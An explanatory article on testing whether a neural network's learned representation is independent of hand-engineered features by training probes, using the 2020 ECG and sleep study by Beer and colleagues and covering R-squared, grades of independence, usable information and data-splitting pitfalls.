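# Testing whether a learned representation is independent of known features by predicting those features from it

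## The question, the procedure and the study that set it out

A neural network that classifies heart recordings, images or molecules first turns each input into a list of numbers, called a learned representation, and then computes its answer from that list. For most kinds of data, people had chosen features to summarize it long before neural networks existed. A cardiologist, for example, may describe a heart recording by the average time between beats, or by how much that time varies. This raises the question of whether the learned representation contains these known features in another form or is independent of them.

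One way to test whether a learned representation is independent of known features is to train a second model, a probe, to predict those features from it, and to score the predictions on data the probe has not seen. Good predictions show that the representation contains information about the features. Predictions no better than guessing the average suggest independence, but this evidence is weaker because a probe can also fail if it is too simple or had too little training data. In *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals*, Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues (2020) built this test into a method for steering a network away from what doctors already know.

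### Representations, features and probes

A network consists of layers, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes many examples paired with the right answer, called the label (y), and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The layers that turn the raw input into the learned representation, g, form the encoder. A final layer predicts the label from g. Older systems mostly relied on human experts to choose informative descriptors, according to the review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). A deep network can instead start from raw data such as pixels or atomic coordinates and learn a representation from which the label is easier to predict.

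Known features, written f, are quantities that people define in advance and compute from the same input by a fixed formula. Many papers call them hand-engineered or handcrafted features. Because f and g both come from the same recording, one should expect some relation between them. Independence is unusual and generally takes deliberate effort to achieve.

Looking at the two lists can't show whether g is independent of f, because the numbers in g have no names. Even if no single number in a 512-number representation tracks the heart rate, a weighted sum of forty of them may give it almost exactly. The probe searches for such a combination by learning to predict f from g while the encoder's weights stay fixed. Some researchers use a linear probe, which can only form weighted sums. Others use a small neural network, which can also find curved and conditional relations.

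A probe's success on the data it was trained on means very little. For example, if there are 300 recordings, each represented by 512 numbers, a linear probe has more adjustable weights than examples and can usually fit any set of target values perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore train the probe on one part of the data and score it on another, held-out part. Many studies also use a separate validation set to choose settings, such as how strongly to penalize large weights, so that the held-out data do not influence those choices.

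The usual score is R-squared, which compares the probe with the dullest possible competitor, a model that ignores g and predicts the mean every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the mean)

Suppose four held-out recordings have heart rates of 60, 70, 80 and 90 beats per minute. Predicting the mean, 75, each time gives squared errors of 225, 25, 25 and 225, which total 500. A probe that predicts 65, 70, 80 and 85 has squared errors that total 50, so its R-squared is 1 − 50/500 = 0.9. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean scores below 0. When there are several known features, each has its own R-squared, and researchers commonly average them.

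The representation g is independent of the known features f when knowing g does not change the joint probability distribution of f. This definition does not involve a probe, and a score from one probe on one set of held-out recordings is evidence about whether g and f are independent.

### Why anyone wants independence

Some researchers want to know whether a network has found something new. For example, in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict sudden cardiac death from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They used more than 440,000 ECGs from Sweden. Scientific American reported that cardiologists had studied ECG waveforms for decades without finding a pattern that reliably indicated a high risk of cardiac arrest. The network's predictions led the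 team to such a pattern, in which a dip called the S-wave is missing from one of the ECG's standard views of the heart.

In the published *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee for the journal notes that the missing dip correlates with conditions cardiologists already recognise, including a tilt in the heart's electrical axis. The referee asks how much the new pattern adds, a question that applies to any such finding. The team replied that it adds independent signal of about the same size as the signal from one such tilt, left axis deviation. "Independent" has a narrower meaning here than in the definition above. The new pattern keeps its own predictive weight in a regression that also includes left axis deviation, but the two may still be correlated, as the referee said they were.

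Novelty also matters outside medicine. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes a way to extract new chess concepts from the internal representations of AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself. A concept would not be new if every strong player could already name it.

Tom Beer's plain-language account of the 2020 study, *Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery*, shows why a researcher might want a representation to be fully independent of known features, not just to add something to them. Beer imagines discovery in rounds. In the first round, a network learns the task freely, and experts work out which aspects of the signal it relies on and turn them into features. In the next round, a new network has to learn the task with a representation independent of those features, so that whatever it finds must come from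 what they left out. If the second network can use the old features again, the experts will spend their time rediscovering them. The rounds continue until they yield no more information.

Other researchers want independence because they need to remove an unwanted quantity from the representation. This may be a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or ethnicity, that a decision should not depend on, or a confounder, a nuisance variable in the data that misleads the network. Côté-Allard, Campbell and colleagues (2019) dealt with a confounder in *Interpreting Deep Learning Features for Myoelectric Control*. They wanted to recognise hand gestures from the electrical activity of forearm muscles in 22 people, but muscle signals differ so much between people that an ordinary network learns features specific to individual participants. They added a branch to the network that tried to tell participants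 apart, and trained the encoder to make that branch fail. Average accuracy across participants rose from 65.03% to 84.43%. A test of independence is the natural next step after any attempt at removal. If the representation wrongly passes, people will keep using it in the belief that the unwanted quantity is gone.

A third group wants to find out which parts of expert knowledge a model contains and what it adds, without removing anything. The largest recent example concerns electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) examined three foundation models, large networks that are first trained on many unlabelled recordings and then used for many tasks. For each model and each of five clinical tasks, the study used linear probes to predict 63 handcrafted features from the model's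 layers. In 847 of the 945 combinations of model, task and feature (89.6%), the feature met the study's criterion for being present. Features that describe the signal's frequencies were the easiest to recover, with a median R-squared between 0.7 and 0.85.

The study also measured how much of the models' performance the known features could reproduce. A simple classifier given only the features that the models had been shown to rely on recovered, on average, 79.3% of the models' advantage over a classifier given random numbers. The figure was about 99% for detecting depression and about 56% for detecting stress. The remainder might come from undiscovered features, or from combinations of known features too complicated for a simple classifier to use.

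Some audits use methods other than predicting f. Duan and Al-Kindi (2026), in *CADENCE*, split the representations of an ECG foundation model into 8,192 separate components and matched these with clinical conditions and waveform shapes. *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (2026) compared errors in predicting people's ages from ten-second pulse recordings made with a light sensor. The average error was 9.28 years using a model's 512-number representation of the recordings, and 9.59 years using heart rate and its variability together with demographic data. The representation therefore holds something about age that those features lack, although part of the gap arises because ten seconds contain only about ten heartbeats, too few to measure variability well. The comparison does not show whether the representation also contains the heart rate, which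 would require training a probe.

### The procedure

In its usual form the test runs as follows.

1. **Fix the known features.** Write down which quantities make up f and compute them for every input. The result will apply to these quantities and to no others.
2. **Split the data.** Decide which inputs will train the encoder, which will train the probe and which will stay out of sight until the end. Where one person supplied several recordings, keep them all in the same part. The EEG audit did so, using splits by subject.
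3. **Train the encoder, then freeze it.** The encoder learns to predict the label, usually with an extra term in its training objective that punishes dependence between g and f. An auditor who wants to examine an existing model skips the training and starts from the frozen model.
4. **Compute g for every input.** Each input now has two lists of numbers, g from the encoder and f from the formulas.
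5. **Train the probe.** It learns on the training data to predict f from g, and the researcher uses validation data, if there are any, to choose its settings.
6. **Score it on the held-out data.** Compute R-squared for each known feature and combine the values by a rule stated in advance.
7. **Repeat with a baseline model.** This is the same encoder trained without the penalty and probed in the same way. If the probe cannot find the features there either, a low score for the penalised encoder reveals little about the penalty.
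8. **Add control runs.** Repeat the test where the right answer is known, for instance on features shuffled among the recordings, which no probe should be able to predict, or on a representation with a dependence planted in it, which the probe ought to find.
9. **Read the scores together and cross-check.** A score near zero from the penalised encoder, next to a clearly higher one from the baseline model, supports independence. A different measure of dependence, one that involves no probe, can confirm it or cast doubt on it.

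A researcher looking for new features also has to show that g still predicts the label, because a representation that contains no information is independent of the known features too. For example, an encoder that outputs 512 zeros for every recording is independent of the heart rate and of everything else, including the label.

### The heart and sleep study of 2020

By 2020, Côté-Allard and colleagues had already trained regressions to predict handcrafted features from each of the six blocks of their muscle-signal network, and scored them by mean squared error. Features describing the signal's strength were easier to predict from the early blocks, while measures of its complexity and features from time-series models were predicted best from the later ones.

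Beer and colleagues wanted to know how much of a network's performance rests on rediscovering existing features. They also wanted a way of "removing" a known feature from what a network can learn, so that it would have to rely on others. For the demonstration they chose two tasks that medicine had already studied thoroughly. Discovery has no agreed measure of success, but in a well-known field researchers can treat a known feature as if it were unknown and check whether the method leads them back to it.

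The first task was to detect atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver and the heartbeat becomes irregular. The recordings came from the 2017 PhysioNet Challenge, a public competition whose single-lead ECGs fell into four classes: normal, atrial fibrillation, other and noisy. Beer and colleagues reduced these to two, atrial fibrillation or not.

Doctors look for two signs of the disorder, and each gave the study a group of known features:

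- The RR intervals are the times from one heartbeat to the next, measured between the tall spikes (R-peaks) of the ECG. In atrial fibrillation they become irregular. Eight features described them, including their median, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and an entropy measure of how unpredictable they are.
- The P-wave is the small bump that comes before the spike in a normal beat, and in atrial fibrillation it may be missing. Seven features described the stretch of signal where it ought to appear, among them the maximum, the standard deviation and the energy.

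In the second task, the network had to detect rapid eye movement (REM) sleep from EEG recordings of sleeping people. For this task, f consisted of four features computed from frequency bands of the signal, a standard way to describe sleep recordings.

For each input the encoder produced a g of 512 numbers. Its training objective had two parts:

loss = λ · HSIC(f, g) + prediction error on the label

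HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, measures dependence by checking whether recordings with similar values of f also tend to have similar values of g. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes this dependence. At λ = 0 the network can learn anything that helps predict the label, and as λ grows it keeps less of what overlaps with f. Beer and colleagues tuned λ to get both good accuracy on the label and enough independence. They preferred HSIC to the alternatives partly because it needs no additional network, whereas adversarial methods such as the one used on the muscle signals train a second network against the encoder.

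The network also joined f to g before the final layer, so that the layer predicting the label received both lists. Beer reports that without this step the team could not get reasonable accuracy and sufficient independence at the same time. RR intervals are highly informative about atrial fibrillation, so training a network without access to them constantly pushes it to rebuild them inside g, which the penalty must counteract. When the final layer already receives the RR features, a copy in g adds nothing. Joining the lists also means that the accuracy of the whole network reveals little about g, since the final layer could be relying entirely on f.

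The team trained the heart network four times: once as the baseline model, once with a penalty on the RR features, once with a penalty on the P-wave features and once with a penalty on both groups. They then used two further networks to examine the representations.

The probe was a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units each that predicted all the known features at once from g. Beer and colleagues trained and scored it on the same split of the data as the main task, so it learned from recordings that the encoder had already been fitted to. They averaged R-squared over the features, compared the result with the baseline model's, and took a value close to zero as a sign of high independence.

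The team used the other network to check whether g was empty. It predicted the label from g alone, without f. They trained and scored it only on the main task's test set, which the encoder had not seen. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains on four and scores on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been scored. Any accuracy above chance would mean that g still held useful information about the label.

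| Recordings | Encoder | Average R-squared, f from g | Accuracy, label from g alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Baseline model | 0.51 (RR), 0.10 (P-wave) | 94% |
| Heart | Penalty on RR features | 0.018 | 57% |
| Heart | Penalty on P-wave features | −0.082 | 58% |
| Heart | Penalty on both | −0.007 | 52% |
| Sleep | Baseline model | 0.72 | 90.5% |
| Sleep | Penalty on frequency bands | −0.037 | 90.3% |

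Without any penalty, the probe removed about half of the squared error in the RR features using the heart network's representation. The network had learned something close to RR intervals from the raw signal, without being given them, because they help to detect the disorder. The P-wave features were much harder to predict even from the baseline model, with an average score of 0.10, so their score had less room to drop. With the penalties, all three averages were near or below zero.

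Accuracy in predicting the label from g fell along with them. The baseline representation alone classified 94% of the recordings correctly. A penalty on either group of features reduced this to 57% or 58%, and a penalty on both reduced it to 52%. Chance accuracy would be 50% if the two classes were equally common.

The results for the sleep recordings were quite different. The frequency-band features were the easiest to predict from a baseline representation, with an average R-squared of 0.72, and the penalty reduced that to −0.037. Accuracy from g alone fell only from 90.5% to 90.3%. By these measures, the encoder had lost the frequency-band information but kept nearly all the information needed to recognise REM sleep.

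To see what the constrained networks relied on instead, Beer and colleagues used class activation maps, which show how much each moment of a signal contributes to a given class. They aligned the maps on a landmark, such as the R-peak in an ECG, scaled them to a common range and averaged them over the test set. When the penalty removed one of the two signs that doctors use, the activation shifted towards the other. In the network with the penalty on RR features, the average map rose about 300 milliseconds before the R-peak and fell about 100 milliseconds before it, almost exactly where the P-wave occurs. In the network with the penalty on P-wave features, the activation moved towards the R-peak, from which RR intervals are measured.

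Beer and colleagues concluded from the heart recordings that networks trained to detect atrial fibrillation are probably rediscovering known features, because g retained so little information about the label once both groups of features were removed. They read the shifting activation maps as evidence that the method can lead a researcher to a feature left out of f, because in each case it had led them to one they already knew was there.

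They used the sleep recordings as a trial run for testing the hypothesis that eye movements matter for classifying sleep from EEG. They concluded that removing the frequency bands can direct a researcher's attention to patterns that would otherwise stay hidden. Beer adds two limits to both results. Activation maps mostly suit features with a definite place in the signal, such as the shape of a wave, and an expert still has to look at the averaged map and work out what quantity, if any, it corresponds to.

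## What a score of zero says about independence

Beer and colleagues took an average R-squared close to zero as a sign of high independence. Even with a perfect probe and unlimited data, a score of exactly zero for every known feature establishes only mean independence, which is weaker than independence and still allows g to contain a lot of information about f.

### Three grades of independence

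The weakest grade of independence is zero correlation, which holds when every known feature has zero covariance with every number in g. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and it is zero when the best straight line relating them is flat. *LEACE* (2023), a paper about removing concepts from representations, proves that when the known feature is a category, linear probes do no better than a constant guess if and only if every covariance is zero. *MidSteer* (2026) uses the same equivalence for squared error, on which R-squared is based.

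Mean independence is stronger. A known feature f is mean independent of g when E[f | g], the average of f among all inputs that share a particular g, is the same for every g. The spread of f may still change with g. For example, heart rate can be mean independent of g even if it ranges from 70 to 80 at one value of g and from 50 to 100 at another, as long as both groups average 75. Also, f can be mean independent of g without g being mean independent of f.

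Full independence, the strongest grade, requires the whole joint distribution of f to stay the same for every g, including the features' spread and how they vary together.

Independence implies mean independence, which implies zero correlation, but the reverse implications don't hold in general. If f and g are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, all three are equivalent and a linear probe is enough to test for independence. But a network's representation and a set of hand-engineered features are not guaranteed to be jointly normal.

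### The best score any probe could reach

A probe is some function h that turns g into a prediction of f. Its average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(f − h(g))²] = E[Var(f | g)] + E[(E[f | g] − h(g))²]

The term E[Var(f | g)] is the scatter of f among inputs with the same g, and no probe can reduce it. The remaining term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the averages E[f | g], and it disappears when the probe predicts exactly those averages. The total variance of f is the same scatter plus the variance of the averages, so the highest R-squared that any probe could reach is:

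best R² = 1 − E[Var(f | g)] / Var(f) = Var(E[f | g]) / Var(f)

Suppose g takes the values 0 and 1 equally often. The heart rate averages 70 when g is 0 and 80 when g is 1, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The averages have a variance of 25 and the heart rates within each group have a variance of 100, so the best possible R-squared for predicting heart rate from g is 25/125 = 0.2, regardless of the size of the network or the amount of data.

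Bickel (2022), in *Measures of independence and functional dependence*, derives the same ratio as the largest squared correlation between one variable and any function of another. The ratio equals 1 only if g determines f completely. A ratio of zero means that E[f | g] is constant, which is called mean independence, but as Bickel notes, this does not guarantee that f and g are independent.

The result applies to each known feature separately, even if one probe predicts them all at once, as in the 2020 study. Such a probe minimises the sum of the squared errors, which is smallest when each output equals the conditional average of its feature. The probe therefore does not learn how the features vary together.

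### Dependence that a zero can hide

Three small examples show what can go wrong at each grade.

A linear probe can score 0 even when the representation completely determines the feature. For example, the representation g could be a single number with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the feature could be f = g² − 1. Because g and −g give the same f, f has no overall tendency to rise or fall as g increases. The covariance is E[g³] − E[g] = 0, so the best straight line for predicting f from g is flat, and a linear probe scores 0. A probe that can square its input scores 1.

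BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* contains a trained network with this kind of dependence. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, trained a small network on short texts to predict eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text mentions a food or contains a person's name. At one layer, the network represents each of seven features by a direction, a weighted sum of the layer's numbers. Entrants had to find the eighth feature and explain how the network stored it.

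The eighth feature was whether the text mentions a country. The network stored it along the same direction as food. The sum was positive if the text mentioned food and negative if it did not, and it was close to zero if the text mentioned a country and far from zero if it did not. Food and country were practically unrelated in the texts, so the network stored two separate facts in one number.

One entrant scored probes for country by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random text with the feature above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A linear probe reached 0.487 and a small neural network reached 0.987. The square of the food sum reached 0.976 on its own. Another entrant got 94.7% accuracy with one direction and 97.3% with two, so a single direction may not hold all the information.

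A linear probe for country scored 0.99 in the layer before the puzzle layer, 0.43 in the puzzle layer and 0.96 in the layer after. The layer after receives only the puzzle layer's 64 numbers, so those numbers still contained the information about country. BlueDot built the network as a puzzle and describes it as an exception, so it shows that a network can store a feature in a form that a linear probe reads poorly, but not how often networks do.

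Training can also push a network towards such an arrangement. One entrant trained a new network to stop a linear classifier from predicting country from two of its numbers. The linear classifier's AUC fell to 0.519, but a small neural network still reached 0.974. An independence penalty that covers only linear dependence could have the same effect.

In the second example, no probe can predict f from g, however flexible it is. Let g again be standard normal, and let f be g multiplied by +1 or −1, chosen by a fair coin flip. If g is 2, for example, f is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The average of f is 0 for every value of g, so the best possible R-squared is 0. But f² = g², so a probe that predicts f² from g would score 1.

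In practice f and g are both computed from the same input, and the coin stands for something in the input that g leaves out. For example, a known feature might be the change in heart rate between the first and second halves of a recording. If g contained the size of the change but not its direction, and rises and falls of each size were equally common, every probe for the change would score zero.

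The third example needs two known features. Let f₁ and f₂ be independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let g = f₁ × f₂. In heart recordings, f₁ might show whether heart rate is above or below its median, and f₂ whether heart rate variability is above or below its median. Then g would show only whether the two agree. If g is +1, the flips are either both +1 or both −1, so each is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the same is true if g is −1. Each feature by itself is therefore independent of g, but the pair is not, because g rules out two of the four possible combinations. A probe that predicts the product f₁ × f₂ from g would score 1.

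| Relation | Linear probe for f | Best possible probe for f | A target that reveals the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = g² − 1 | 0 | 1 | f itself, with a nonlinear probe |
| f = g × coin | 0 | 0 | f² (score 1) |
| g = f₁ × f₂ | 0 | 0 for each feature | f₁ × f₂ (score 1) |

### Predicting more than the features themselves

To fix this, the researcher keeps the encoder and g unchanged and trains more probes to predict quantities computed from f, such as squares and products.

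This works because f and g are independent exactly when no probe can predict any function of f from g better than by guessing that function's mean. If f and g are independent, f has the same distribution for every value of g, so any function of f also has the same mean for every value of g. Conversely, suppose no probe can do better than guessing the mean for any function of f. This includes functions that equal 1 when f falls in a certain range and 0 otherwise, whose mean is the probability that f falls in that range. Since none of these probabilities change with g, the distribution of f doesn't either, so f and g are independent by definition.

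For a single known feature f, threshold indicators are enough. Each equals 1 when f is greater than some number t and 0 otherwise. In *A new measure of dependence*, Azadkia and Roudaki (2025) take the best possible R-squared for predicting each indicator from the representation g, then average it over thresholds distributed like f. They prove that this average is 0 exactly when f and g are independent, and 1 exactly when g determines f.

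When f is g times a coin, the best R-squared depends heavily on the threshold t. At t = 0, the median, it is 0, because f is positive half the time whatever g is. At t = 1 it is about 0.41, since f can exceed 1 only if g is greater than 1 or less than −1. At t = 2 it is about 0.49. The average over all thresholds is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. A researcher who tried only the median would miss the dependence, so it is worth including some thresholds far into the tails.

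With several known features, the ranges have to be joint, such as "f₁ is above s and f₂ is above t". The indicator of a joint range is the product of the separate indicators. In the example with two coins, the best prediction of the indicator that both are +1 has an R-squared of 1/3, although neither coin is predictable alone. *Kernel Integrated R²* (Roudaki, Gavioli-Akilagun and colleagues, 2026) extends the threshold measure to several features at once, and other tests also address joint independence directly.

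It makes sense to subtract each feature's mean before squaring it or multiplying it by another feature. Suppose heart rates are normally distributed with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, and g contains the distance from 75 but not whether the rate is above or below it. A probe for the squared distance from 75 can score 1, but a probe for the squared heart rate can score less than 0.01. This is because the squared heart rate is almost a linear function of the heart rate over this range, and g does not help to predict the heart rate.

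No finite list of targets covers every case. If g is the product of three coins, none of the single features or products of two can be predicted from g, and only the product of all three reveals the dependence. The number of targets also grows quickly. The 15 features in the heart study have 15 squares, 105 products of two and 455 products of three, and with that many targets some would score above zero by chance. A reasonable compromise is to choose a short list in advance: the squares, a few thresholds per feature and the products of pairs of related features.

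The 2020 study did not report such targets. Its training aimed for full independence, since its penalty, HSIC, is zero only in that case (given some technical conditions), but the probes tested only the conditional averages. Some of the known features, such as the standard deviation of the RR intervals, measure the spread of heartbeats within one recording. Predicting them doesn't show whether g is related to the spread of a feature, such as the median RR interval, across recordings.

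### R-squared as a measure of information

The mutual information between f and g is the average reduction in uncertainty about f from learning g. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, which suits a test of independence. But *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out that it also counts information that nobody has the computing power to extract. An encrypted message about the sender's plans has high mutual information with those plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is almost useless to anyone else.

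Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a chosen family of predictors. Each predictor gives a probability distribution for f, and its surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) it gave to the true value. The definition compares the best predictors in the family with and without access to g:

usable information from g to f = lowest average surprise without g − lowest average surprise with g

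Usable information equals mutual information if the family contains every possible predictor. R-squared corresponds to a much smaller family, whose predictors output a normal distribution with a fixed variance and can change only its mean. If that variance is ½, the surprise of the true value of f is the squared error plus a constant. Xu and colleagues show that when the mean must be a linear function of g, the usable information is the R-squared of the best linear probe multiplied by the variance of f. If the mean can be any function of g, the same calculation gives Var(E[f | g]), the numerator of the best possible R-squared.

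This explains why a probe for f fails when f is g times a random sign. Here g determines the magnitude of f exactly, so the mutual information is infinite, but a predictor with a fixed width cannot represent that magnitude. If the predictors can also adjust the width, the usable information rises from 0 to about 0.92 bits.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high mutual information with a feature but low usable information if it encodes the feature in a highly nonlinear form. Further processing can make the information usable, although it cannot increase the mutual information. The layer after BlueDot's puzzle layer made the information about country usable in this way.

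A representation trained to hide something from one family of predictors may still allow another family to recover it. Xu and colleagues tested this on three datasets common in fairness research. They trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network, then tried to recover the attribute with other types. The methods hid the attribute well from the type used in training but failed to hide it from the others.

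If f and g are jointly normal, R-squared alone determines the mutual information in bits:

I = −½ log₂(1 − R²)

An R-squared of 0.5 corresponds to half a bit, and 0.9 to about 1.66 bits. If the formula applied to the RR features in the heart study, the baseline model's average score of 0.51 would correspond to about half a bit per feature, and the penalised encoder's 0.018 would correspond to about 0.013 bits. These conversions are rough because the scores are averages and nothing suggests that the features and the representation are jointly normal.

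When f is normal but its relation to g can take any form, the formula gives the minimum information that g contains about f. A normal distribution has the most uncertainty of any distribution with the same variance, so a probe that reduces the squared error must remove at least the corresponding amount of uncertainty. With a score of 0.9, g must contain at least 1.66 bits about f, but with a score of 0 the minimum is 0 bits, which is true of any g and so doesn't show independence.

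### Independent in one population, dependent in another

Whether f and g are independent depends on the inputs as well as on the encoder. In the earlier example, f = g² − 1, a linear probe scores 0 because the positive and negative values of g cancel out. If a new dataset contains only inputs with positive g, a linear probe trained on it can score 0.88, although neither the encoder nor the formula for f has changed.

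Full independence can break down too, when the new data differ in something related to both f and g. The obvious candidate is the label, because g is supposed to help predict it and the known features usually do as well. If the label has two classes, and f and g each carry information about it, they cannot be independent both in the whole population and inside each class. This follows for covariances from a standard identity, in which q is the share of one class:

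overall covariance = average covariance within the classes + q(1 − q) × (difference in mean f) × (difference in mean g)

Suppose the classes are equally common, and their means differ by 2 in f and by 1 in g. The last term is then 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, so the overall covariance is zero only if the covariance within the classes averages −0.5. Suppose it is −0.5 in each class. If one class then shrinks to a tenth of the inputs, the last term falls to 0.18 and the overall covariance becomes −0.32, so f and g become correlated just because the mix of classes changed.

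The heart study had a shift of about this size between its raw data and its test. Only 771 of its 8,482 recordings, about 9%, showed atrial fibrillation, and Beer and colleagues upsampled them until the two classes were equally common, so their scores apply to this balanced mix. A representation that is independent of the RR features in that mix may still depend on them in the original recordings, or among patients who all have the disorder.

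He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a linear version of this conflict for two-valued labels and attributes. They also used *LEACE* to erase one attribute from image representations, then tested whether it could still be detected among images with the same label. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, traces of the erased attribute remained in all four models. The more strongly the label and the attribute were associated, the more the results among images with the same label differed from those for all images.

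They also examined chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After the erasure, an attack that predicted the chest tube from the representations did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so the erasure seemed to have worked. But the chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

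*LEACE* guarantees zero covariance only on the data used to compute the erasure. A linear probe trained and scored on those same data must therefore score at chance, which is no evidence about new data. An encoder trained with an independence penalty raises a similar concern, because it learned to avoid encoding the known feature f on its training inputs. A claim of independence should therefore name the population it was tested on, including the mix of labels. Anyone who uses the encoder at a different hospital or on a different patient group needs to run the probe again there.

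## Choosing the known features and splitting the data

A claim of independence applies only to the known features chosen for the test. In the 2020 sleep experiment, these were the shares of the signal's power in four frequency bands. Sleep experts also look for spindles, which are bursts of brain activity lasting 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Beer and colleagues found that the penalised network still responded clearly to spindles, because band powers computed over a whole segment do not capture such a brief, local shape. At most, the representation was independent of these four band powers, which are a small part of what sleep experts know.

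### Assembling the list

Textbooks, feature catalogues and older prediction models are good places to find known features. Beer and colleagues took their heart features from an earlier system for classifying atrial fibrillation. They checked that the features were relevant by training a small network to predict the label from f alone. It reached 93.9% accuracy with the RR features, 87.3% with the P-wave features and 69.5% with the frequency bands. Training does little to make an encoder represent a feature that doesn't help predict the label, so a low score when predicting such a feature from the representation is unsurprising even without a penalty.

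*Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery* proposes rounds of discovery that add each newly discovered feature to the list of known features, f, and keep the old ones.

It also helps to include properties of the measurement, such as the device, the noise level and the recording's length. The heart recordings lasted between 9 and 61 seconds, and Beer and colleagues padded them with zeros to 60 seconds. Because their network averages over time, g could easily reflect how much of the input was padding. A longer recording also has more chances to include an unusually short or long RR interval, so a probe might partly predict the minimum and maximum intervals from length alone. A separate score for length would show whether it can be predicted from g.

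Each known feature should be defined by a formula, because one name can stand for several quantities. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* fixed its 63 features in advance and printed their formulas, some of which are fast approximations. For example, its version of sample entropy uses the average sizes of changes in the signal, whereas the standard version counts matching patterns. Its highest frequency band runs from 30 to 45 cycles per second but stops at 35 in the sleep dataset. A score for either feature therefore applies to the quantity the study computed, which may differ from what other studies call by the same name.

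### Grouping correlated features

The eight RR features partly duplicate one another. The square of the root mean square equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, so any two of these quantities determine the third. If a list contains six measures of variability and one of heart rate, an average over the list mostly describes variability.

Researchers can group features by what they measure, or by their correlations in the training data, and report a score for each family. The EEG audit sorted its features into six families, including frequency content, complexity and relations between channels. When it kept only one feature from each cluster with correlations above 0.8, its results for the families barely changed. Every feature should still get its own probe score, because two features with a correlation of 0.8 share only 64% of their variance, and g might depend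 on the rest.

Families of features can also overlap. When Beer and colleagues penalised RR features of the heartbeat, label accuracy dropped sharply, which they attribute to the high correlation between RR and P-wave features. Suppressing RR information therefore also removes some P-wave information. Probing the same encoder for the P-wave features would show how much, but they reported scores only for the penalised features.

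### Preparing the features

Some features hardly vary. If a feature is zero in 990 of 1,000 recordings and 150 recordings go into the test set, there is about a 20% chance that the test set contains none of the ten nonzero recordings. The denominator of R-squared is then zero. If the test set contains one or two of them, they determine almost the whole score. It may be better to replace the feature with a yes-or-no target, or to report that independence from the feature cannot be tested with this data.

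The EEG audit flagged its approximation of the Higuchi fractal dimension, a measure of a signal's roughness, as nearly constant in four of five datasets. This may be because the formula gives a positive value only if the signal changes more over short gaps than over long ones, and replaces negative values with zero. EEG signals usually change more over longer gaps, so most recordings would get a zero. The audit kept the flagged feature, but a probe's failure to predict it is little evidence of whether the representation encodes roughness.

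Other features have a few enormous values. Suppose 99 held-out recordings have energies with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a loose electrode gives one more recording an energy of 100. A probe that predicts the 99 perfectly and predicts 0 for the last has a total squared error of 10,000. Predicting the mean of all 100 every time gives 9,999, so the probe's R-squared is about zero.

Taking logarithms often solves this for positive quantities, as the EEG audit did for its band energies, and using ranks is another option. Neither transformation affects full independence, because f is independent of g exactly when log f is. Both can affect mean independence, so the researcher should choose the transformation before seeing any scores. Dividing by a robust measure of spread only changes the units, so the extreme value stays just as extreme. Clipping large values works but discards information.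 Adding a yes-or-no target for whether the value was above the limit can partly restore it.

Missing values need similar care. For example, software cannot compute P-wave features if it finds no heartbeats, which probably happens most often in noisy recordings. Dropping those recordings restricts the claim to clean ones, and filling the gaps with the mean gives the probe false targets. It is better to leave the missing values out of that feature's score and train another probe to predict whether the value is missing.

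Each category should have its own column of zeros and ones rather than an arbitrary number. If a normal, left-tilted and right-tilted heart axis are coded as 0, 1 and 2, the probe has to treat left as halfway between normal and right. As with the indicators for ranges of a numerical feature, if no possible probe can predict any of these columns better than guessing, the categorical feature is fully independent of g.

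All means, limits and scales should be computed from the training data alone. The EEG audit included checks in its code to confirm that no test data had entered an earlier stage. Any procedure that removes f from g should also be fitted only on the training data, after the split.

### Why the probe needs fresh data

The most damaging mistake in splitting the data is to train the probe on the same examples used to train a penalised encoder. Suppose f is heart rate and e is an unrelated property of the recording, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

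1. Without a penalty, the encoder computes g = 0.6f + 0.8e. The best linear probe predicts 0.6g and has an R-squared of 0.36.
2. The penalty measures dependence only on the training recordings. A network with enough weights can memorise a separate adjustment for each of them. If each adjustment is −0.6f, then g = 0.8e throughout the training data.
3. The network has no memorised adjustment for a new recording, so there g is still 0.6f + 0.8e.
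4. A probe trained on the encoder's training recordings finds no relation between g and f. It learns to predict the mean.
5. On new recordings it continues to predict the mean and scores 0.
6. A probe trained on other new recordings learns to predict 0.6g and scores 0.36.

The mistake is only in the probe's training data, and it is easy to miss because the test recordings in step 5 are new to both the encoder and the probe.

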